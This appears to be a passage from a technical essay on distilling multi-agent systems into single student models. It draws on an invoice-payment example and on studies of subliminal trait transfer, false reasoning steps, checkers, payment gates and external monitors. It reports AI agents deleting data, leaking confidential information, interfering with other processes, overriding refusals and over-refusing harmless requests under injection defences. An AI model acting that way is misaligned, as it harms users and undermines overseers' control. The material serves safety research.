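| AIME 2025 | 37.92% | 40.00% | 12.71% |
| AMC 2023 | 89.06% | 87.66% | 57.03% |
| MATH-500 | 92.19% | 90.93% | 65.52% |

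Each AIME competition has only 30 questions, so one question is worth more than three points. *One Symptom, Three Levers* reports that scores on such tests can vary by as much as 15 points between random seeds, so the small changes after training on unaided responses may be due to chance. The fall of 35 points on AIME 2024, along with large falls on the other three tests, is much too large to attribute to chance.

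When the model was given the solution, it wrote short responses because it didn't have to search for the answer. The student learned to write as though it didn't have to search either. On one AIME problem, a student of a better-informed teacher found only some of the conditions that a grid of digits had to satisfy, stopped, and answered 1,000. A model trained with rewards kept questioning its work, found another condition, and reached the correct answer, 45.

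### A test of whether the doubt words matter

Training on short responses might hurt a model simply because they are short. To test whether the doubt words themselves matter, Kim and colleagues penalised them during ordinary reward training. This training normally gives credit to every token in a successful solution, but they set the credit for each of the ten words to −0.5 or lower, even in correct solutions. The model wrote shorter responses and scored lower than it did without the penalty, though the drop was smaller than with a teacher that had seen the solution.

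This is reasonable evidence that discouraging doubt causes some of the damage. But a penalty on "wait" and "check" also discourages the checking that usually follows those words, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of expressing less doubt from the effect of checking less. Penalising ten equally common neutral words would show how much of the drop comes from interfering with the model's usual phrasing.

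The effect depends on the task. In chemistry, where the questions were of only six types, the same kind of self-distillation made responses shorter and more accurate. Kim and colleagues then varied the number of mathematics problems used in training. With up to 128 problems, the student quickly scored well on them, with responses up to eight times shorter. But its performance on unfamiliar problems fell, and the drop was largest when it had trained on the fewest problems. Similarly, the invoice company's student might become confident and do well on routine invoices, which make up most of the test cases, but badly on a new type of fraud.

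Asking the teacher to sound less certain didn't solve the problem. When instructed to include as much uncertainty as possible, the model used 31.4 doubt words per response with access to the solution, far fewer than the 182.5 it used without the solution. Students of this teacher did slightly better but still lost much of their mathematical ability.

### What counting doubt words says about honesty

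The word count is a fairly good measure of how much doubt a model expresses. A judge model that counted every expression of doubt, not just the ten words, found 21.4 per response before self-distillation and 9.2 after. The student also seems to have become more certain internally, since the average entropy of its next-token predictions fell from 0.378 to 0.248. Its honesty problem is therefore that it became more certain without gaining the information that made the teacher certain, not that it hid doubts it still had.

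But the count doesn't show whether the doubts are in the right places. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examined cases in which a reasoning model questioned its work without having met an obvious error. On average, only 24% of these doubts came when the reasoning had gone wrong. Doubt can be useful even when it is poorly placed, since adding a short phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" to failed attempts corrected about 15% of them. But when about three-quarters of a model's doubts fall on correct work, they don't give readers an accurate picture of where it might be wrong.

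A student could therefore remain honest after losing most of its doubt words, if it has become reliable enough not to need them. But if it makes more errors without expressing more doubt, it could become less trustworthy even while keeping all of those words.

### Correct answers with false steps

That second possibility occurred in a study of medical reasoning. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.2 write out its reasoning twice for each of 10,178 medical exam questions, and trained Qwen3-8B on the results. They then tested the student on 1,273 new questions. A judge model, Kimi-K2.6, checked each step of the student's reasoning separately for factual errors.

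| Measure | Before distillation | After distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, single attempt | 72.9% | 76.3% |
| Correct, majority vote of 64 attempts | 74.7% | 84.1% |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.096 | 0.034 |
| Steps with a factual error | 30.6% | 50.3% |

The teacher's error rate was 17.3%, so a student that copied its accuracy should have made fewer false statements than before. Instead, the student's rate rose from 30.6% to 50.3%, which gives a retention ratio of (50.3 − 30.6) / (17.3 − 30.6) = −1.5. Calibration improved because it concerns the final answer, and a student can assign sensible probabilities to four options while giving false reasons for choosing one.

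The amount of hedging barely rose, from 0.40 to 0.42 on the paper's measure. Hedged steps were about 24 points more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones, both before and after training, so the hedges still helped a reader find the weaker steps within a response. But a reader who judged the whole response by how cautious it sounded could not tell that its error rate had risen by nearly 20 points.

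Jiang and colleagues tested several ways the judge might have produced this result. They had already told it to ignore tone and confidence. Averaged over questions, the increase in errors was 16.1 points on the full test. It was 14.2 points when they hid the correct answer from the judge, and 18.6 when they swapped the models' usual styles by rewriting the original model's steps as prose and the student's as an outline. It was 15.2 when they divided the text into blocks of equal word count, so that longer steps did not have more chances to contain an error. Other judges found fewer errors overall but still found an increase.

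Two clinicians also labelled the same 450 steps without knowing which model had written them. They found increases of 13.0 and 12.9 points, and rated the teacher's steps the most accurate. They agreed on 82% of the labels, so the exact error rates are uncertain, but the increase is well supported.

Removing wrong answers from the training data wouldn't solve the problem. On questions that the student answered correctly both before and after distillation, the share of false steps still rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. If a developer trained another model on these correct answers, more than a third of the steps in its training data would be false.

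### Where the medical effect did not appear

The researchers repeated the test with other student models and in other subjects. The accuracy figures below are for single attempts, and the medical rows use samples of 500 questions.

| Student and subject | Correct answers | Steps with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, medicine | 71.6% → 74.4% | 29.7% → 49.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, medicine | 74.6% → 80.8% | 31.5% → 37.9% |
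| Qwen3-32B, medicine | 81.8% → 84.2% | 22.8% → 30.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medicine | 66.8% → 73.6% | 31.2% → 45.5% |
| Mistral-7B, medicine | 48.6% → 67.6% | 56.5% → 49.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, school science | 92.6% → 94.6% | 9.2% → 8.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, school mathematics | 92.4% → 92.6% | 6.7% → 11.3% |

In school science, the student already had most of the information and the explanations were short, so it had few gaps to fill with invented details. The mathematics result is less informative about the information gap because the teacher's steps contained more errors than the original student's.

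Mistral-7B started out so weak that training may have given it basic competence along with the teacher's style. But its improvement is doubtful, because the judge did not rate 14.9% of the model's steps after training, compared with 0.1% before. If all the steps left unrated after training were wrong, the improvement would disappear.

Some of the harm came from privileged information in the strict sense. When DeepSeek couldn't produce enough correct traces for a question, the researchers showed it the right option and asked it to reason toward that option. These traces made up only 4.3% of the training data, but leaving them out cut the increase in errors by about a quarter, from 16.0 to 11.8 points.

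The rest may come from the gap in medical knowledge. A teacher with enough knowledge can state confidently why a symptom rules out a disease, and a student without that knowledge can learn to write similar sentences with the wrong facts in them. Consistent with this, a weaker teacher, Qwen3-14B, raised the share of false steps to only 41.1%, and the larger Qwen students degraded less than the 8-billion-parameter one. Mistral-7B, which probably had the least medical knowledge, fits this explanation less well, and Jiang and colleagues say they haven't identified the full cause.

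### Reasoning backward from a known answer

When a model can't solve a problem, a common way to fill the gap in training data is to show it the answer. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of this practice. Qwen3-8B wrote solutions to 935 mathematics problems under two conditions, one where it saw only the problem and one where it also saw the final answer and had to write reasoning that reached it. The researchers kept only the correct solutions and trained a separate copy of the model on each set.

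On MATH-500, the copy trained on unaided solutions scored 95.1%, close to the original model's 95.2%. The other copy scored 78.9%, a loss of 16.2 points relative to the first copy. The loss was zero on the easiest problems and 27.2 points on AIME problems. Shorter training texts don't explain the loss, because a copy trained on unaided solutions cut to the same length still scored 95.0%.

The researchers then kept the answer visible and changed only the instruction.

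| Instruction to the model that sees the answer | Student's score on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Write reasoning that arrives at this answer | 78.9% |
| Derive the solution from scratch and state the answer only at the end | 90.7% |
| Two more neutral instructions | 93.7% and 94.3% |
| (Answer not shown) | 95.1% |

Asking the model to derive the solution first recovered 11.8 of the 16.2 points, and the neutral instructions recovered nearly all of them. Most of the harm therefore came from asking the model to justify a known answer. This seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' results, where simply asking the model to solve the problem, with the solution in view, produced very harmful training data. The results probably differ because Kim and colleagues showed the model a full worked solution, which it could condense, while Lee and colleagues showed it only the final answer, so it still had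 to work out most of the solution itself.

Models stated the answer in the first fifth of their reasoning in 47.4% of solutions when they were shown it, compared with 26.6% when they weren't. The student picked up this habit and stated answers early on new problems, where it wasn't shown the answer. Lee and colleagues trained a student only on the solutions that gave the answer early, and it scored 64.2%. When they deleted the line where the answer first appeared in each solution, about 1.4% of the text, the score rose to 88.8%. Across eight models, the increase in early answers when the answer was visible correlated at 0.96 with the later loss in accuracy, so developers can look for this habit before training.

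The same method also damaged students that learned to write code, but it had no clear effect on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science. Lee and colleagues scored only the chosen option on those tests, so they could have missed the kind of harm seen in the medical student, whose reasons got worse while its choices improved.

A company with an archive of past decisions could easily make this mistake. Suppose the archive shows that a person held a payment, but not why. If the company asks a model to explain the decision, the model may write that the account number didn't match the supplier's record, even though it never saw that record. The decision is correct, so the example passes the filter, and the student learns to cite records it hasn't read.

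### What to record about each trace

A developer can't reliably recover this history from a finished trace, so the system has to record it as it runs.

| What to record | Invoice example | How the developer can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the writer could see | The worker had the checker's verdict and the supplier's record | Find claims that depend on information outside the student's input |
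| Whether the student can get the same information | The lookup tool will remain, but the checker won't | Add the lookup to the trace, or remove the claim |
| The exact instruction | "Decide whether to pay" or "Explain why we held this payment" | Leave out explanations written to fit a known decision |
| The source of each factual claim | The tool result that contains the account number | Remove claims that have no source |
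| The student's success rate without help | Five correct decisions in eight attempts | Set the confidence that the student should express |

If the student keeps the lookup tool, the checker's confirmation can become a lookup in the trace, as it would in *Harness-Zero*. If the student doesn't have the tool, it should be trained to say that it can't confirm the account and to ask a person to check. Changing "confirmed" to "probably confirmed" in the training text would not be enough, because the student would still imply that it had looked.

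The method of correction also matters. *One Symptom, Three Levers* describes an experiment in which Kara and Ersoy compared a teacher that saw a complete reference solution to one that saw the student's own reasoning with only the wrong steps rewritten. The second teacher's students scored 5.27 points higher. The complete solution changed the teacher's predictions even where the student was already right, while the targeted corrections left those steps unchanged. A developer who records which words a reviewer changed and what the reviewer could see can train on the corrections without teaching the student to copy the reviewer's certainty.

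## Unwanted traits that pass through filtered data

A student can acquire a preference, or a tendency to misbehave, from training data that show no sign of it. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) named this effect. Khalifa and colleagues could prevent cheating by removing the visible cheats from their data, but in subliminal learning there are no visibly bad examples to remove.

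### Learning to love owls from lists of numbers

The main experiment had five steps.

1. The researchers told a model to love owls. This model was the teacher.
2. The teacher continued lists of numbers.
3. A filter discarded any response that wasn't a list of numbers in the required format.
4. A copy of the original model, without the instruction about owls, trained on the remaining lists. This was the student.
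5. The researchers asked the student questions such as which animal it liked best.

The student named owls much more often than the original model did, and also more often than a control student trained on lists from a teacher with no such instruction. Results were similar for other animals and for trees. When the teacher was a misaligned model, the student became misaligned too, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Traits also passed through code and through correct, harmless-looking mathematical reasoning. Neither people nor language models could reliably detect the traits in the data.

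The effect can be large. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and a teacher model with a preference for wolves. With the default system prompt, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%. When the system prompt identified the model as ChatGPT in both training and testing, the share reached 97.9%.

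### Why unrelated data can carry a trait

Cloud and colleagues proved that if a teacher and student start from the same weights, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student toward the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. The theorem applies to training by gradient descent, which adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss.

A hypothetical model with two weights, a and b, shows why. Its answer to a number question is a + b, its preference for owls is a, and both weights start at 0. Training the teacher to prefer owls sets a to 1, which also changes its number answer from 0 to 1. The student starts with both weights at 0 and trains only on the teacher's number answer. Gradient descent raises both weights equally until a = b = 0.5. The student then gives the same number answer as the teacher and has half of the teacher's preference for owls.

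The shared starting point matters because another model may use its weights differently. If that model's number answer were b − a, the same training would end at a = −0.5 and reduce the student's preference for owls.

In the general case, let Δ be the change in weights that turned the original model into the teacher, and let the matrix J describe how the training outputs respond to small changes in the weights. With a squared-error loss and step size η, the student's first step is ηJᵀJΔ. Its overlap with the teacher's change is

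Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The overlap is zero only if the teacher's change has no effect on the training outputs. But moving toward the teacher overall doesn't guarantee that every trait transfers. Real training also takes many steps, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem holds near the shared start and doesn't guarantee that later steps point the same way.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, examined the later training steps of a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The teacher had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs that its training ignored. The student trained only to match the spare outputs on images of random noise, yet it recognised 55% of digits, compared with 10% for guessing. The overlap between the training updates for imitating the teacher and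 those for learning digits was tiny at each step but positive on 78% of steps. When the researchers removed this overlap, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student matched the spare outputs as well as before.

This is a concrete mechanism for part of Yudkowsky's objection to imitation.

### How much the shared base matters

In Cloud and colleagues' tests, lists from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano passed its traits to a student based on the same model but not to one based on Qwen2.5. Traits did pass between two different models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier model.

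In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) examined what teacher and student need to share. They used small Pythia models, most with 160 million parameters, and counted the students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
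| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer can therefore happen without a shared base, but it is usually far weaker. Exceptions included a gain of 61.1 points between models that differed in both starting weights and data order. A company can reduce the risk, but not eliminate it, by picking a student from another model family.

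### What the student learns, and how strongly

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) explain the effect with steering vectors in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that pushes a model's behaviour in one direction when added to its internal activations. They found that an instruction like "You love cats" acts much like a steering vector, and that a student trained on the resulting number lists learns to produce a similar vector by itself. Undoing the student's change along that direction removed more than half of the trait.

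Their account also helps to predict which traits will pass. Among 16 animals, there were four whose vectors couldn't make the original model prefer them, and preferences for those four didn't transfer at all. But Tang and colleagues found that how well a vector could steer the student didn't improve the prediction once they accounted for how strongly the teacher preferred the animal. Testing each component directly for the trait may be just as informative, and it takes less work.

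The effect depends heavily on how the model is trained. Most of these experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also usually disappeared when the system prompt in the test differed from the one in training. They concluded that the effect was a fragile artifact of LoRA.

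In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) correct part of this. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest possible LoRA add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights in training. However, other ways of restraining the training also strengthened the effect, as did adding more data, and Tang and colleagues saw transfer with all the weights in training as well. LoRA is a common way to save money when training a student, so a company may well choose the riskier method.

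Lost refusals can transfer too, as well as harmless traits such as a liking for cats. Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, suppressed a teacher's refusals by steering it, had it answer harmless prompts, and trained students on the answers. With the strongest steering, the Qwen2.5-7B teacher complied with 92% of harmful requests and its student with 60%. Without steering, the figures were 4% and 6%. The student's compliance therefore rose by (60 − 6) / (92 − 4) = 61% as much as the teacher's. Ordinary training on harmless answers explains very little of the student's rise, since the control student, whose teacher was not steered, had trained on the same prompts.

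With Llama-2-7B, by contrast, the student complied with only 5% of harmful requests when the teacher complied with 45%, but with 33% when the teacher complied with 97%. A test with a mildly flawed teacher could therefore be falsely reassuring.

On-policy distillation doesn't prevent unwanted traits from passing to the student, even though the student writes all the training text. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026), misaligned Llama-3.1-8B teachers gave misaligned answers 83.3% of the time. The original model did so 6.7% of the time, students trained on the teachers' filtered answers 57.6%, and students trained on-policy 67.2%. When the prompts were mathematics problems, the on-policy rate was only 24.5%. In a separate test, removing misaligned student answers before each update made no difference. An aligned teacher could also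 repair a misaligned student in the same way, so the choice of teacher can matter more than the content of the text.

Changing the data can help. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* traces the effect to a few tokens at which teachers with different traits would produce different outputs. Leaving these tokens out of training mostly stopped the transfer, but finding them requires some idea of which trait to look for. Rewording the prompts usually stopped it too, although *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which traits survived faithful paraphrasing.

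### Agents that learned to delete

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested whether an agent's way of acting can transfer. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 150 tasks that called for deleting something, such as a spam account. This teacher then wrote plans for 400 runs of harmless tasks, such as recording test results. The researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "remove" or "wipe". They trained a fresh copy of Llama on the remaining plans, an average of 145.

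The test had 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, in which the student could destroy something or take a milder step. A second test actually ran the tools, lasted up to eight turns, and let the student look things up before acting.

One of the two control students learned from a teacher trained on random harmless tasks. The other, the *format-matched control*, learned from a teacher trained on the same 150 tasks but with a reversible tool in place of each destructive one.

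| Model | Destructive action first, single turn | Destructive action first, several turns | Episodes that ended in destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Random-task control | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Format-matched control | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deletion teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The controls show that part of the single-turn effect is unrelated to deletion. The teachers' plans were short and went straight to an action, and a student that copies this habit will sometimes pick a destructive action. Once the agents could investigate first, both controls fell close to the base model on their first action, but the deletion teacher's student stayed 20.0 points above the format-matched control. That difference is the best evidence that the trait itself transferred.

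The size of the effect is very uncertain. In the single-turn test, the three students trained with different random seeds scored 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. All three were above the base model, but the lowest was barely above the format-matched control's average. Dang and colleagues also had another model audit the filtered plans, and it found one more to remove. Retraining without that plan raised the 8.8% student to 27.8%. If a company trains one student and finds nothing wrong, that is therefore only weak evidence that the next one will be fine.

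The researchers couldn't identify what carried the trait. The surviving plans used milder tools than the format-matched control's plans did, so copying the visible choices should have made the student more cautious. The filter removed 39% to 84% of the deletion teacher's plans and almost none of the controls', so the selection of surviving tasks may have carried information that no single plan contained. But the trait still transferred in larger models, where the filter kept most of the data.

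The small dataset is also puzzling because most demonstrations use tens of thousands of examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026). The agent result may therefore depend on something other than the mechanism in the number experiments.

The cross-model results don't settle whether the trait can pass between model families, which would be evidence against the shared-base condition. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 16.2% to 25.5% after training on the Llama teacher's plans, but this 9.3-point rise is smaller than the 15.2 points that random tasks added in the Llama student, and Qwen had no control of its own. A test with shell commands is more suggestive of transfer. Qwen's tendency to use one particular command first rose from 0% to 45%, while a Llama control didn't change, but the test had only 20 tasks.

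The students still obeyed in nearly all cases when written instructions forbade destruction. Dang and colleagues also trained a teacher to destroy things only after a trigger phrase, and its students didn't acquire the rule. That teacher was only weakly trained, but the result fits the steering-vector account, since a push that is the same on every input can't easily represent a condition. If that account is right, a general tendency to hurry could pass from the invoice worker to the student without explicit examples, while a rule about payments above $1,000 would need them.

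### Removing the harmful steps

Dixit found that harmless tool-use traces made Llama 3.3 70B leak confidential information more often, and also tested traces that contained misconduct. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 1,000 traces in which an agent did its task but also interfered with other programs. In one, an agent analysing students' work slowed down an unrelated process to free up computing power. Gemini then removed the harmful steps to make a filtered version.

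| Training traces | Runs in which the model leaked information |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| With harmful actions | 24.9% |
| The same traces with harmful actions removed | 24.6% |
| Harmless from the start | 15.5% |

Filtering made no measurable difference. About half of the increase over the base model (10.9 of 20.3 points) also appeared with traces that were harmless from the start, so the data's harmful origin explains at most the other half.

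Gemini and Llama belong to different model families, so this effect is probably different from the one in the number lists. Dixit describes it as a form of *phantom transfer*, in which a trait survives in ordinary text after filtering. Feng and colleagues note that readers can often find faint traces of the trait in such text.

A simpler possible cause of the leaks is the filter's instructions to Gemini, which were to remove the agent's checks of its own permissions and of available resources, along with the harmful actions. The filtered traces may therefore show an agent that starts work without checking whether it is allowed to. Dixit didn't test whether this contributed to the leaks.

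### What a checker can hide

Suppose the invoice worker's prompt stresses speed, and the worker tends to pay first and verify later. The checker rejects the bad payments, so the system's output looks sound, and the company trains a student on the approved runs. But the worker still has the tendency, and it wrote most of the approved text. If that text carries the tendency, the student may acquire it and then work without a checker.

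This is an inference, because Dang and colleagues filtered the output of a single teacher, and none of these experiments trained a student on the approved output of a decomposed system. The risk should be greatest when the student starts from the same base model as the flawed component. Ordinary quality checks offer little protection because they don't test for unwanted traits. In *AgentArk*, for example, Luo and colleagues used a verifier that checked each final answer against the correct one but did not check the reasoning.

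The checker's own traits might also reach the student if the company uses the checker's scores as rewards. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, had students write invented syllables or numbers, which a judge with a favourite animal then scored. The students saw no text from the judge. In 17 of 48 combinations of student, judge, type of text and pair of animals, the student's preference shifted reliably toward the judge's favourite. A typical shift changed the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%, too little to change which animal the student usually named. Judges from another model family produced no detectable transfer. But when the judges liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers, some students' answers did change.

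A direct test would give the worker a known flaw, have the checker block every visible instance, and train students on the approved runs. It would then compare them with students of the same system with an unflawed worker. Given the spread in Dang and colleagues' results, the test would need many more than three seeds.

### Starting from new weights

Distillation can also fail to pass on unwanted abilities. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) studies *unlearning*, which is training meant to remove an ability from a model. Unlearning usually only suppresses the ability, and a little further training brings it back.

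The researchers trained small models on English and Korean, then suppressed the Korean. They then trained a new, randomly initialized model to match the suppressed model's outputs. When they trained both on Korean text, the suppressed model quickly regained the language. The new model learned it much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen Korean. They found the same pattern when they suppressed multiplication and division.

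Another test shows that the starting weights made the difference. This time the teacher had never seen Korean. One student started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights, and both learned to match the teacher almost perfectly. The first student still regained Korean much faster, so the two differed in what they could easily learn even though they had behaved almost identically.

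This fits the finding that subliminal learning is strongest when teacher and student start from the same weights. But Lee and colleagues tested abilities, not tendencies such as deleting files. Their suppressed teacher had also largely stopped showing the unwanted ability, while the invoice worker would still have its bad habit even with the checker in place. The results therefore don't establish that starting a student from new weights would protect it from the worker's habit.

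Training from random weights is also far too expensive for most companies. As a compromise, the researchers damaged the suppressed model's weights and then repaired them through distillation:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + αβ × random noise

Here α sets how much of the old model to discard, and β sets the strength of the noise. More damage made the unlearning harder to reverse but took more computation to repair. At its strongest, the method produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one retrained without the unwanted data, using 60% to 80% of the computation that retraining needed. On Gemma-2-2B, a more realistic model, the method lowered general knowledge scores by about 5% and had no clear advantage over other methods.

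Training the student from random weights would probably also lose safeguards. A base model that already refuses fraudulent requests may keep some of that caution through distillation, even if nothing in the invoice data requires it. Without that base model, the company would have to include examples of every safeguard it wants in the training data.

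## Safeguards that depend on separate parts

The invoice assistant has four structural safeguards: a separate checker, a gate that holds large payments, a restriction that stops the checker from seeing the supplier's email, and human-readable messages between the parts. A single student model can reproduce some of what these safeguards achieve, but how much varies widely.

### A separate checker

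Suppose the worker makes errors on 500 of 10,000 invoices. If an independent checker misses 10% of those errors, 50 remain. If one model does both jobs, makes the same number of errors and misses 60% of them, 300 remain.

Models do tend to overlook their own mistakes. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compares how often a model corrects an error in its own answer with how often it corrects the same error in someone else's text. The gap, which the paper calls a blind spot, averaged 64.5% and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. These figures compare two correction rates, so they can't replace the invented 60%. Making the models continue with a word such as "But" or "However" led them to correct more of their errors, so they often had the knowledge they needed. Training on critiques and corrections might therefore close part of the gap.

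A more direct test found little benefit from separation alone. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them. It caught 27.1% of the errors in a fresh session that contained only the finished piece, and 28.3% in a session that also contained the history of its production. At those rates, the invoice system would leave errors on about 3.6% of invoices either way. Song first reported a clear advantage for the fresh session, but withdrew that conclusion after excluding a run whose records might not have been the model's raw output. The fresh session still did better than a second review in the same session, which caught fewer errors than the first and raised more false alarms.

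The invoice checker should do better than Song's reviewers because it has evidence to check against. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey, found that models did not generally succeed at correcting themselves when they relied on their own feedback, but did well when they had reliable feedback from outside. A student that can still look up the supplier's record keeps most of this advantage.

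The checker's 10% miss rate also has to be measured on the worker's actual errors. Suppose a fifth of those errors involve skilful forgeries, and the checker misses 90% of these but only 5% of the rest. Its overall miss rate is then 22% (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05), and errors remain on 1.1% of invoices instead of 0.5%. A checker built on the same model as the worker is especially likely to share its weaknesses.

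A company can restore the separation by calling the student twice, the second time in a fresh context that contains only the account numbers. This adds one short model call per payment.

### A limit that code enforces

The gate holds every payment above $1,000 that reaches it without approval. A student that asks for approval 99% of the time would make about ten unapproved payments in 1,000 such cases, and its chance of making none would be about 1 in 23,000 (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). A rate of 99% is optimistic for a converted rule, since the habits in *Harness-Zero* reappeared 82.3% of the time on average.

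Showing that a student almost never breaks the rule takes a great many tests. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still consistent with a clean result at 95% confidence:

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
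|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |

Running 30,000 trials may be affordable, but writing 30,000 realistic, independent cases is much harder, because a thousand emails from one template mostly test the same thing. The calculation also assumes that future invoices resemble the test cases. A fraudster who can keep trying will look for wording that works, so an average failure rate of 1 in 10,000 gives little protection once someone finds it.

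Testing the gate takes a few cases just above and below the limit, plus a search for ways around it, which may well exist. For example, a student could pay a $1,200 invoice in two instalments of $600, and a gate that checks each payment separately would hold neither. The company can fix this by adding up the payments to each supplier, which again takes a few lines of code.

### Must the safeguard be outside the model?

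Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that training can't make an agent's actions safe, so limits have to be enforced outside the model. They contrast text with actions. Instructions for building a weapon are harmful whoever asks for them, so a model can learn to recognise them from examples. But a command to send $900 to a certain account looks the same whether or not the company authorised it.

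An action goes too far when it uses authority the user didn't grant. The command itself doesn't show what authority the user granted, or whether the instruction came from the user or from a stranger's email. Li and Zhao conclude that an external monitor with a record of the granted authority should check each action and then permit it, narrow it, or refer it to a person.

Nobody can judge the payment from the command alone, but the model's prompt can supply the missing information. The company can write the $1,000 rule there, and the harness can label the email as coming from outside. The safeguard then depends on whether the model acts on this information.

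*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving ten models a request, a document that set out what a job permitted, and a list of tools, and asking which tools to use. The models failed on 45.2% to 66.6% of 1,543 requests, mostly by choosing tools they shouldn't have used. When a broader tool needed fewer details to operate, they failed on 75.0% to 97.8% of requests. An invoice assistant might similarly choose a tool that pays every outstanding invoice over one that needs an invoice number.

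The scoring probably exaggerates the danger, because it counted any tool outside the smallest sufficient set as overreach, even if the tool was harmless, and nobody had told the models to use as little authority as possible. When given an explicit written policy on when to act and when to ask, three models in Pochampally's test chose correctly at least 97% of the time. So models can follow a written limit, though 97% is still far below what the gate provides.

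The argument also includes two testable claims: that safety training can make an agent less safe, and that no training on inputs and outputs can teach safe action, only surface patterns that go along with it. Most of the evidence for both comes from *The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026), which tested small models with and without extra training to resist malicious instructions.

| Model and extra training | Agent tasks completed | Attacks refused | Harmless requests refused |
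|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, none | 86.6% | 82.7% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, StruQ | 80.4% | 37.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, SecAlign | 63.9% | 26.7% | 24.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | – | 79.6% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Meta SecAlign | 85.6% | 68.0% | 0.2% |
| Mistral-7B, none | 50.5% | 12.8% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B, StruQ | 14.4% | 18.0% | 54.5% |
| Mistral-7B, SecAlign | 1.0% | 6.6% | 36.1% |

The table supports the first claim, at least for these methods on models of this size. The drops may be exaggerated, since the test set was designed to use attacks that an undefended model refuses and a defended one obeys. Meta SecAlign also did far less damage than the other methods.

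But the top row counts against the second claim. With no external monitor, Llama-3-8B refused 82.7% of the attacks and none of the harmless requests, so its ordinary training had given it much of the relevant judgement. Li and Zhao concede this in their opening example, where the undefended model refuses to delete a user's account and the defended one goes ahead. Mistral's 12.8% shows that ordinary training doesn't always produce such judgement. A model can still learn it, as the agents trained on their own failures did, becoming both more cautious and more useful.

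The argument for the gate is therefore that it is more reliable. A learned rule sometimes fails, and there is little reason to accept that for a limit as simple as $1,000. Li and Zhao go further and suggest that external enforcement is a reason to remove safety training from the model. That would be a mistake for the invoice company, because its gate lets through every fraud under the limit. They also list specifying A for open-ended tasks as an unsolved problem, and those tasks are where a model's judgement matters most.

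External enforcement also has limits. Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that if an agent can write and run any program, no filter can recognise every program that behaves like a given dangerous one. The gate avoids this problem because it only has to compare numbers from a fixed payment tool. If the student also had a command line and the company's banking password, the gate would protect very little.

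### Information that a part never receives

The supplier's email can't influence the checker because the checker never receives it. A student that reads the email can learn to discount urgent language, as the student trained on System 2 Attention learned to discount users' opinions. But a new kind of appeal might still influence the student.

An evaluator can measure this by keeping the invoice and the supplier's record the same, rewriting the email in a hundred ways, and counting how often the decision changes. Any changes in the checker's decision would come only from randomness in the model's sampling.

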